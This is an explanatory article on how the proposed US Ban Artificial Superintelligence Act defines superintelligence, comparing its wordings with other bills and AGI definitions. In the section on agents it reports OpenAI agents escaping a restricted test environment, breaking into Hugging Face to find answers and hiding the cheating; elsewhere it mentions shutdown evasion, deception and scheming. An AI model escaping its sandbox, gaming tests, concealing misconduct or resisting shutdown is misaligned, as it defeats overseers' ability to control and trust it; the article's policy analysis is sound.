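# How the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence and which AI systems it covers

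## The bill and its two published definitions

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI). The term generally means AI far more capable than humans in nearly all fields. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

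Under the bill, an AI system counts as ASI if it meets either of two tests. The first compares the system's cognitive performance with that of humans. The second is whether the system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The wording of both tests changed between announcement and introduction. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, the first test covered systems that "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, that the introduced bill requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The second test gained the word "destruction" alongside "disempowerment". The two versions therefore differ on whether equalling humans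 is enough, so a claim about what "the bill" covers depends on which wording it uses.

### The basic terms

An AI model is a program that developers train by running it on very large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. ChatGPT is a product that runs on such models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The bill would temporarily pause the development of "advanced" systems, which it identifies by their training compute. Stan gives the threshold as 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly the speed of one recent data-centre AI chip, would need more than 300 years to perform that many, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. Neither test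 for ASI includes training compute, either in the summary or in the press accounts of the introduced bill.

An agent is a model that is given a goal and tools, such as a web browser, and then takes many steps by itself. Agents are part of the reason for the bill. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) describes an episode that Sen. Bernie Sanders cited in his announcement. During a safety test, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got out of their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

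Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that roughly equals humans across most cognitive work, though there is no agreed definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the ordinary usage of AGI as AI that could equal human reasoning and of superintelligence as AI that surpasses AGI, and called both theoretical. Narrow AI is limited to particular tasks, like a chess program that can beat every living player but is useless for anything else.

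Few people keep to these distinctions. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) criticizes the research literature for often using AGI and superintelligence interchangeably. Roll Call reported that President Donald Trump said, in the week the bill was introduced, that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. That usage would cover all AI, including spam filters. A law that sends people to prison needs a more precise definition. The announced definition already blurred the line between AGI and superintelligence by including systems that only match humans, which most people would call AGI.

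### From announcement to introduction

As of 3 September, the sponsors had published a one-page summary but no bill. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office called the act "forthcoming legislation", and Axios noted that the full text was not yet out. But the Washington Examiner, in *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), reported that day that Sanders had "introduced legislation". Any definition quoted from the public material of early September comes from the summary, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to the later text.

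The sponsors presented the bill as a way of holding AI companies to promises they had already made. The press release quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. It also cites a similar commitment that Anthropic made in 2023. The sponsors argued that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to act on these commitments.

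Sanders spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington, and the next day he and a group of AI experts briefed senators at the Capitol. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. They had given it first to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published that morning as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Sanders's office posted the text online with a section-by-section summary.

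Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Others who share the sponsors' worry did not endorse it, including Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach."

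The bill had no number when it was introduced, and as of early December 2026 there was no sign of a committee referral, further cosponsors or a revised text. From the start, the Associated Press gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules, and under a president who had resisted calls for more oversight. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs, and could change the definition a second time.

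### The two wordings side by side

The announced definition is in the sponsors' own words, from the summary of 3 September. The right-hand column of the table quotes three press accounts of the introduced definition, published between 23 and 25 September. These are journalists' paraphrases of the bill, not statutory text.

| Element | Announced definition (sponsors' summary, 3 September) | Introduced definition (press paraphrases, 23–25 September) |
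|---|---|---|
| First test: comparison with humans | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" (Fortune, Roll Call); "beats" (Stan) |
| First test: what is compared | "human cognitive performance and capabilities" | "human cognitive performance" (Stan); "human cognitive ability" (Fortune); "human cognition" (Roll Call) |
| First test: breadth | "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | "in most domains or tasks" (Stan); "across domains" (Roll Call) |
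| First test: modification | "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" | No mention in the three accounts of the definition |
| Link between the tests | "Or" | "or" (Fortune, Roll Call); two separate ways of qualifying (Stan) |
| Second test: ability | "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" | The same words (Fortune); "able to plan and carry out" (Stan) |
| Second test: harm | "the disempowerment of humanity" | "destruction or disempowerment of humanity" (Fortune, Stan); "destroying humanity" (Roll Call) |
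| Second test: the U.S. government | "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | No mention in the three accounts of the definition |

The right-hand column is quite reliable on the second test. The Associated Press report in Fortune reproduces the phrase "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" exactly as it appeared in the summary, which suggests that its reporter worked closely from the bill and that the new word "destruction" comes from the bill too. Stan also adds "destruction".

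The evidence on the first test is good but thinner. All three accounts describe a system that exceeds or beats humans, and none mentions matching them. But people can drop words like "match" when they shorten a definition, as the sponsors' own staff did. Their press release described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence" on the same day the summary said "match or exceed". Because three outlets agree, a real change of wording is the more likely explanation. Only Stan reports the word "most". Her sentence keeps the summary's pairing "domains or tasks" and links to the bill text, so it is probably faithful. The Associated Press left out the question of breadth.

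The press accounts do not mention the modification clause or the clause about the U.S. government, but this is not evidence that the sponsors deleted either one. A reporter summarizing a definition in one sentence will leave out its qualifying clauses first.

If the reported changes are right, both changes to the first test narrow it. A system that performs exactly as well as humans at every kind of cognitive work would meet the test as announced, but not as introduced, because matching humans is no longer enough. If a system beats humans at 40% of cognitive tasks, in fields as varied as contract law and organic chemistry, and trails them at the rest, a regulator could argue that its strengths cover the "broad range" in the announced test, but they would fall short of the "most" in the introduced one.

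The second test may have broadened instead, because it now also refers to destroying humanity. Under the announced wording, a defendant could have argued that a system able to design a lethal pathogen, but unable to govern anyone, was dangerous without being a means of "disempowerment". The new word rules out that argument, though it may be redundant, since a system that can destroy humanity can presumably also disempower it.

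In the announced wording, the modification clause applies only to the first test. The second has no equivalent clause for a system that would need further work before it could disempower anybody. The first test refers to "an artificial intelligence system" and the second to "AI systems". The plural might allow a regulator to count the combined abilities of many agents working together, as the OpenAI agents did, though a one-page summary is weak support for such a fine reading. The words "including by" mean that overthrowing the US government alone would count as disempowering humanity. "Undermining" that government would also count, which is a much lower bar than most people would expect from that description.

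### Why either test is enough

The word "or" joins the two tests, so a system that meets either one is ASI. Danger is not part of the first test, so a system that outperformed humans across the required range would be illegal even if its developer could show it was harmless. Under the second test, a system that did poorly at most human work would still be ASI if it were capable of disempowering humanity, because general ability is not required. To comply with the law, a developer has to avoid meeting either test, and evidence that satisfies a regulator on one is irrelevant to the other.

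Neither test in the announced definition mentions control, which is odd given how the sponsors talk about the bill. Casar said in the press release that Congress should ban "AI systems too powerful to control", and Sanders told the Associated Press that he worried about a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". Under the definition, a system that matched human cognition across a broad range of tasks would be ASI even if people could fully control it, while a system they could not control would not be ASI if it fell short of both tests.

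The press release comes closer to a test of whether people can control a system. It says the act would ban systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow human governments, as well as "systems that have dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", meaning systems that can keep running when their operators try to switch them off. The summary released with it does not include this criterion in its definition. It mentions subverting shutdown commands later, among the duties of the new federal agency, which would "supervise the removal" of that and similar abilities.

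Under the press release's wording, a developer's model that could evade shutdown would be banned, whereas under the summary's it would need repair and could lawfully exist once repaired. The summary is the better guide to what the sponsors meant on 3 September, since it sets out a definition and the press release only describes one. The introduced bill seems to have taken up part of the idea in another form, as Casar pointed reporters to its separate ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans.

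### What would follow for a system that meets the definition

The ban covers development as well as deployment, so it would apply even if a company kept a superintelligent system inside its own laboratory. It is also permanent, whereas the pause on advanced systems would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its rules. The summary includes no provision for licensing ASI development.

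If such a system exists anyway, the agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". For software, that presumably means deleting every copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The summary contains no procedure for this or for establishing beforehand that a system is ASI. Under the agency's other task, a frontier model with a dangerous ability would lose that ability but would not be destroyed.

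Sanders and Casar set the maximum penalty for a person at 20 years in prison, which they compared with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty". The summary does not define that phrase, which ordinarily means the forced dissolution of a company or the loss of its right to do business. Most American companies are created under state law, so a federal law would need its own way to impose this penalty. One possibility is revoking the charter that, according to Stan, any company building or selling advanced AI would need from the new department after the pause. That would stop the company from building or selling advanced AI, but would not necessarily dissolve it.

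Under the summary, these penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's "pauses and prohibitions", so even an unsuccessful effort to build ASI could be a crime. By the same wording, a company that trained an advanced system during the pause could face the same penalties as one that had built a superintelligence. The introduced bill may distinguish more finely between violations, since the Associated Press described the 20-year term as applying "in some cases".

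Sanders and Casar also want to prevent ASI development outside the United States. According to their summary, the bill would make it US policy to pursue that goal through international agreements and tools such as export controls. Under the introduced bill, the new department would work with the State Department to seek these agreements. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause before such an agreement is in place.

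## How the definition compares with others of superintelligence and AGI

An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines artificial superintelligence partly in the same words as the Sanders–Casar summary, but a system has to do more to qualify. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the bill, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025.

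### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition

S. 2938 would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy rather than ban superintelligence. Developers of the largest models, identified by training compute, would have to take part and would be fined at least $1 million a day if they refused. The program would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and would draw up options for the government, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Hawley and Blumenthal could use a loose definition because no fine depends on whether a system is superintelligent, but Sanders and Casar attach prison terms to their definition.

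Under S. 2938, ASI is AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, all of" these characteristics:

- It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behavior.
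- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and that pose grave risks to humanity.

Because the definition requires "all" of these, a system that lacks any one is not ASI. A model that outperformed every human scientist but stopped after each answer to wait for the next question would not meet the autonomy requirement. The self-modification requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because the system need only "potentially exhibit" the capacity, and the changes need only be ones that "could plausibly" escape control. A model that writes and runs code and has access to its own training software might satisfy that wording.

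By mid-2026 the bill had not moved since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It had two cosponsors, one from each party.

### What the two bills share

The summary's definition shares two long phrases with the one in S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill: "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit", which differs only in its commas, and "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", which is identical. Both definitions also refer to "domains or tasks", but S. 2938 has "most" where the summary has "a broad range of". The overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, but neither the summary nor the press release credits the bill, and both pairs of sponsors could have drawn on an earlier text.

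If Stan paraphrased the introduced definition faithfully, its breadth is now "most domains or tasks", as in S. 2938. But it now requires a system to beat humans, while S. 2938 only requires a system to match them.

Legisletter's one-sentence paraphrase of the S. 2938 definition keeps "match or exceed" but omits "can easily be modified to exhibit", although the official text has both. Press accounts of the introduced Sanders–Casar bill omit both phrases. Judging from this one example, the missing modification clause is weak evidence that the Sanders–Casar definition differs from the one in S. 2938, and the missing "match" is better evidence.

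The larger difference is that Sanders and Casar took one of the characteristics in S. 2938, performance, and made it sufficient by itself. Under the announced definition, a model that equals human experts in law, medicine, engineering and most other fields is ASI even if it only answers questions and cannot alter its own weights. S. 2938 would classify that model as ASI only if someone could easily add autonomy and the capacity to modify itself, both of which it lacks.

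S. 2938 also treats danger differently. It makes risk to humanity part of the self-modification requirement, so a system has to be broadly capable as well as hard to control. Sanders and Casar put danger in their second test, which doesn't require broad capability. A specialized system that could overthrow the US government through cyberattacks, but was useless for anything else, would meet that test as announced. It would fall outside S. 2938, which requires at least human-level performance in most domains.

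The Sanders–Casar bill still addresses self-modification. According to Roll Call, the precursor characteristics in the introduced version include a system's capacity to modify its own functions and its capacity to deceive humans. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, also addresses deception, listing "scheming behavior" among the problems the Department of Energy would test for. It would have the government study systems that behave this way rather than prohibit them, as the Sanders–Casar bill would.

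### Definitions from outside Congress

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the term, tentatively defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This sets the threshold far above human level. A system that beat people by a few percent in every field would not "greatly" exceed them, and one that was vastly better at science and mathematics but poor at persuasion and strategy would not exceed them in "virtually all" domains. A prosecutor would need to know how large a margin counts as great, but Bostrom did not need to specify one to reason about what such an intellect could do.

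Other general definitions are a little less demanding. *Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article on proposals of this kind, describes systems that would "surpass human cognitive abilities in nearly all domains", but does not say they must do so "greatly".

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", a standard at least as strict as Bostrom's. A system that outperformed most specialists would not qualify, because it would have to be significantly better than even the best person at nearly every cognitive task.

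Sanders's March 2026 draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new AI data centers, quotes this Statement's demand for a prohibition on superintelligence but not its definition. Six months later he announced a definition with a much lower threshold, so supporting the Statement does not imply supporting the bill. Someone could want to prohibit machines that outthink everybody at nearly everything but allow one that equals an ordinary accountant or engineer.

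The bill also differs from the Statement in making its prohibition permanent. The Statement's prohibition would end if there were "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, together with strong public support. A permanent ban has a greater downside when its threshold for superintelligence is lower, because it rules out more systems that might turn out to be safe.

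The findings in Sanders's data center bill also quote a lower threshold than any of these, from a March 2023 open letter. More than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and researchers signed the letter, which asked laboratories to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Comparing systems with a particular model avoids having to decide how well humans perform, but the threshold goes out of date quickly, and frontier developers passed this one long ago.

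British lawmakers have also taken up the idea of a ban, Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (TIME, 2026).

OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" is surprisingly strong, since AGI usually means AI that roughly equals humans.

If the definition of superintelligence in the bill as introduced covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, its threshold is close to OpenAI's threshold for AGI. OpenAI's is harder to reach in two respects. The system has to be highly autonomous, and "economically valuable work" includes a good deal of physical labor, while the bill considers only cognition.

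The table orders the definitions roughly from the highest line to the lowest.

| Definition | Term | Level | Breadth | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Statement | Superintelligence | "significantly outperform all humans" | "essentially all cognitive tasks" | Far above human level |
| Bostrom | Superintelligence | "greatly exceeds" | "virtually all domains of interest" | Far above human level |
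| *Superintelligence ban* | Superintelligence | "surpass" | "nearly all domains" | Above human level |
| OpenAI charter | AGI | "outperform" | "most economically valuable work" | Above human level, with high autonomy |
| Introduced definition, first test, as paraphrased by Stan | ASI | "beats" | "most domains or tasks" | Just above human level |
| S. 2938 | ASI | "match or exceed" | "most domains or tasks" | At human level, with autonomy and self-modification |
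| Announced definition, first test, from Sanders and Casar | ASI | "match or exceed" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | At human level |

### Whether the bill bans AGI under another name

In September 2026 the news site Decrypt and an open letter on the website Unite.AI objected that the announced definition bans AGI under the name of superintelligence. The definition requires only that a system match humans across a broad range of cognitive work. An AGI equals humans across most cognitive work, so on this reasoning every AGI would count as ASI.

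The difference in definitions matters because a voter who hears of a ban on superintelligence will probably picture something like Bostrom's version, while companies such as OpenAI are openly trying to build AGI. It also affects what the public would give up. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Roll Call reported that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Narrow systems could still produce some of these, but a permanent ban on AI that equals human researchers would close off one of the more promising routes to them.

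The objection holds against the announced wording. The problem may be larger than the objection implies, because "a broad range" can be less than "most". A system could match humans in enough fields to count as ASI under that wording, yet fall short in too many others for anyone to call it AGI.

The introduced wording is harder to criticize. "Exceeds" excludes a system that exactly matches humans, but such a system is unlikely ever to exist because AI abilities are uneven. Suppose we divide cognitive work into 100 equally important domains, and a system roughly equals humans overall because its strengths offset its weaknesses. It might beat people in 55 domains and trail them in 45, or the other way round. Most people would call it AGI in both cases, but it would be ASI only in the first, so the introduced definition covers some AGI systems and excludes others.

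The definition also seems to leave no margin between matching humans and superintelligence. Bostrom's "greatly" and the Statement's "significantly" do leave one, and a developer could lawfully work within it under a ban that used either definition. The press accounts of the introduced bill mention no such adverb. If there is none, a system slightly better than people in 51 of the 100 domains would qualify, however "better" is measured. A company with a lawful system just below that threshold could then commit a crime by making a routine upgrade.

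Saying that superintelligence "exceeds" human ability barely distinguishes it from AGI in OpenAI's sense, which already outperforms humans. If most economically valuable work is cognitive, a system that met the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI would very likely also meet the bill's first test. The bill would then prohibit OpenAI from building the AGI its charter describes.

Sanders and Casar could give a full answer on the first test by writing "greatly exceeds" and "virtually all domains" into the bill. That test would then apply much later, to much more powerful systems.

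### The case for a line near human level

The main reason to accept a low threshold is that a ban on superintelligence has to take effect before the dangerous system exists, because afterwards nobody may be able to enforce it. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in his TIME essay *The AI Ban We Need* that once machines are significantly more competent than people across all domains, people will most likely be at their mercy, because no country, company or person knows how to control them. If he is right, the new department's power to supervise the destruction of a superintelligence would be useless against the most dangerous systems.

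Developers also cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. If the line were far above human level, a company could lawfully train increasingly capable models and learn that one had crossed the line only after training it. Setting the line near human level leaves a safety margin in case a company crosses it by mistake.

If AI can improve itself, the step from human level to far above it could be quick. A system that equals human researchers could work on its own successor, and *Superintelligence ban* recounts that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, warned that self-improving AI could rapidly exceed human oversight. A law that applied only to systems far above human level would then give regulators very little time.

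Supporters of the bill make parts of this argument. In a statement that Stan quotes, Sanders compared AI companies to drivers racing towards a cliff, who should brake and not just ease off the gas. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI safety researcher who endorsed the bill, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objected to "playing such games" with it, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. These are reasons to stop early, but they do not establish that human level is the right place to stop. Miotti himself defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans "across all cognitive tasks", which is a much higher threshold than the first test in either version of the bill.

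Hawley and Blumenthal come closer to treating human-level AI as the threshold that matters. Their bill, S. 2938, opens with the view that the United States must set up a testing program as AI advances "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". They want the government to act before AI reaches that level, but by testing systems, which is far easier to justify on uncertain evidence than a permanent ban.

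A ban can take effect early even if it defines superintelligence strictly, because lawmakers can separately prohibit the steps that lead to it, much as governments control enriched uranium as well as nuclear weapons. The introduced bill, S. 5493, takes this approach. A critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), quotes the bill's definition of a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would outlaw any system that displays one of them. Because the bill bans systems with these characteristics, Sanders and Casar lost little by changing "match" to "exceeds" in the definition of superintelligence.

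But the objection about AGI still applies because of the same provision. One of the six characteristics is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A system that equals humans across most cognitive work could very probably do this, since AI research is cognitive work. The introduced bill would therefore ban almost any AGI, even one that never exceeded humans at anything. Raising the threshold in the definition of superintelligence, however far, would not prevent this.

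Casar has since focused more on self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress. He thought it might win Republican support. According to Reason, S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A separate bill would have to define the term, but could do so without comparing machines with people.

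## The first test: human cognitive performance across domains

Under the first test, an AI system is ASI if its cognitive performance compares well enough with that of humans in enough domains or tasks. Anyone applying the test has to decide which humans to compare the system with, what counts as a domain, how many domains are enough, whether speed matters, and whether the "system" is one model or everything connected to it. Sanders and Casar don't settle these questions in their summary, and the press accounts of the introduced bill include no further guidance.

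Which humans a system is compared with matters more than the change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds". Under either wording, the same system could be ASI if compared with the median adult but lawful if compared with the best living specialist, because their abilities differ so much. Researchers face the same choices when they define AGI, and two of their definitions are detailed enough for a regulator to borrow from.

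### Levels of AGI

The earlier of the two comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates an AI system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). It has five levels of performance.

| Level | Performance required | A narrow system they placed there |
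|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, a later chess engine |

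Above the first level, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. To judge a model's written English, an evaluator would compare it with the writing of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks, including mathematics.

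Morris and colleagues call a general system at the Superhuman level "artificial superintelligence". The bill's threshold could be much lower. If "human" in the bill means the median professional, a system would count as ASI at roughly their Competent level, three levels below Superhuman.

A regulator could not adopt this scheme as it stands, because it has no list of tasks. Morris and colleagues also declined to set the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expected it to be "a very high percentage". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses how well an adjudicator could apply various definitions of AGI, adds that the scheme has no set procedure for revising its levels or benchmarks. If a criminal law used the scheme, whoever revised the benchmarks would change what counts as a crime.

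Another criticism is that Morris and colleagues divide breadth only into "narrow" and "general". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five grades instead. An agent reaches the fourth if it can operate successfully across "the majority of human cognitive task domains". That is close to the "most domains" that Stan reports from the introduced bill, but the fourth grade requires an agent only to succeed in those domains, not to outperform anyone.

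### A Definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does supply a list of tasks. It defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed" a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking, and the bill's announced test uses the same phrase. The list is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most major IQ tests. The list covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100 and divided into narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, worth 2 points each. An evaluator gives the system tasks of each kind and awards points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

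| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date because developers have since released much stronger models. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. The closest thing to an update is Benjamin Todd's guess, in his 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, that GPT-5.4, running as an agent, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory. He highly doubted that it would reach 100%.

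The scale stops at human level, so a system that surpasses every living mathematician at calculus gets the same maximum of 2 points as one that matches a proficient adult. The scale could therefore help a regulator decide whether a system matches humans, as the announced wording requires, but not whether it exceeds them.

The total can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for storing long-term memories would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the ordinary average. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, he uses the generalized mean:

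AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores weigh more, until a single zero pulls the result down to almost zero. Fourati averages the results for values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, the total he uses, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

*A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the ten abilities rest on human-centered theories of mind and draw "gerrymandered borders" around intelligence. The objection has some force against a theory of intelligence, but it matters less for the bill, whose first test is meant to compare AI with humans.

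A newer framework from Google DeepMind combines the two approaches. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties and would give a system a percentile in each, comparing it with a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education on the same tasks. They would keep the test questions private so that developers could not train on them, and have a third party check the results. The paper includes only profiles of hypothetical systems. They considered existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

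### Which humans

The median adult is the lowest plausible standard for human performance. This standard is reasonable for things nearly everyone does, such as following a conversation or planning a trip, but not for specialized work. The median American adult cannot read Finnish, draft a patent or interpret a kidney biopsy, so even a mediocre program would count as exceeding human performance at all three. Since most fields of knowledge are specialized, a general-purpose model could pass the test in most of them without performing especially well in any.

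Hendrycks and colleagues use a "well-educated adult" as their standard, which is only slightly more demanding because they deliberately leave out professional knowledge, such as patent law. They wanted to measure general mental ability, and a person can have a lot of it without that kind of training.

Comparing the system with professionals avoids the problem. Todd points out that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not randomly selected people. This is probably the most sensible reading for a regulator too, since professionals would otherwise do the work. But "human cognitive performance" does not specify a percentile. A system at the 60th percentile of surgeons or tax lawyers exceeds the median professional but falls well short of an expert as Morris and colleagues use the term.

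A developer would argue for comparing AI with the best human in each field, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear "superintelligence". *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, another LessWrong post, complains that definitions of AGI often set this standard by accident. For example, a machine that can do anything a human can do on a computer would have to match geniuses, even though the definition seems to require only ordinary ability. This is a good objection to a definition of human-level AI, but a definition of superintelligence arguably should require outperforming geniuses.

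Some definitions are stricter still. Todd cites one from AI Futures, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Under this definition, an ASI must outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 on some scale and the best human 150, an ASI would need 250. Sanders and Casar could use a rule like this to quantify Bostrom's "greatly exceeds".

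The test could also compare a system with an organization. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) reserves the term superintelligence for systems that outperform teams of experts. No individual can design an airliner, so a system that was better than any individual aircraft engineer might still be worse than Boeing at designing one. Under this reading, the ban would take effect very late.

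Another complication is that no single person is good at everything. Suppose a model performs at the 40th percentile of professionals in each of 50 professions. It is below the median in every one, but no living person could match it across all 50. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay in favor of banning superintelligence, lists generality alongside quality and speed as ways in which AI could outperform people. A regulator who counts generality would conclude that this model exceeds human performance, while one who goes field by field, as "in most domains" suggests, would conclude that it does not do so in any field.

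The humans' working conditions also matter. A reader of Todd's essay commented that a mathematician with pencil and paper is far more capable than one without, and more capable still with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues would give the human sample the same instructions and tools as the AI system. This makes for a fair experiment, but professionals rarely work with only the tools a test allows.

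### Which domains, and how many

A domain could be a field of work, such as law, or a mental ability, such as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call their ten abilities "core cognitive domains", so the second reading is plausible. The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Burnell and colleagues place legal, financial, medical, historical and coding knowledge under one part of a single faculty, memory. A model that knew more than any specialist in all five would have a broad range if domains are fields of work, but a narrow one if they are mental abilities.

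Lists of mental abilities also differ. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a separate faculty and list attention and social cognition instead. A model that is excellent at mathematics but very poor at dealing with people would do better on the first list.

Counting tasks is even harder than counting domains, because tasks have no natural unit. The world has about 7,000 languages, and translating from any one into any other could count as a task, which gives about 49 million tasks. A program that only translated could then exceed humans at "most tasks" on any list that included all of these. No court would accept that list, but the phrase "domains or tasks" gives no criteria for a better one. Morris and colleagues thought it impossible to list everything a general system can do, and suggested a benchmark to which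 people would keep adding new tasks.

"Most" ordinarily means more than half, while "a broad range" has no agreed minimum number. Both are looser than the "very high percentage" that Morris and colleagues had in mind for AGI.

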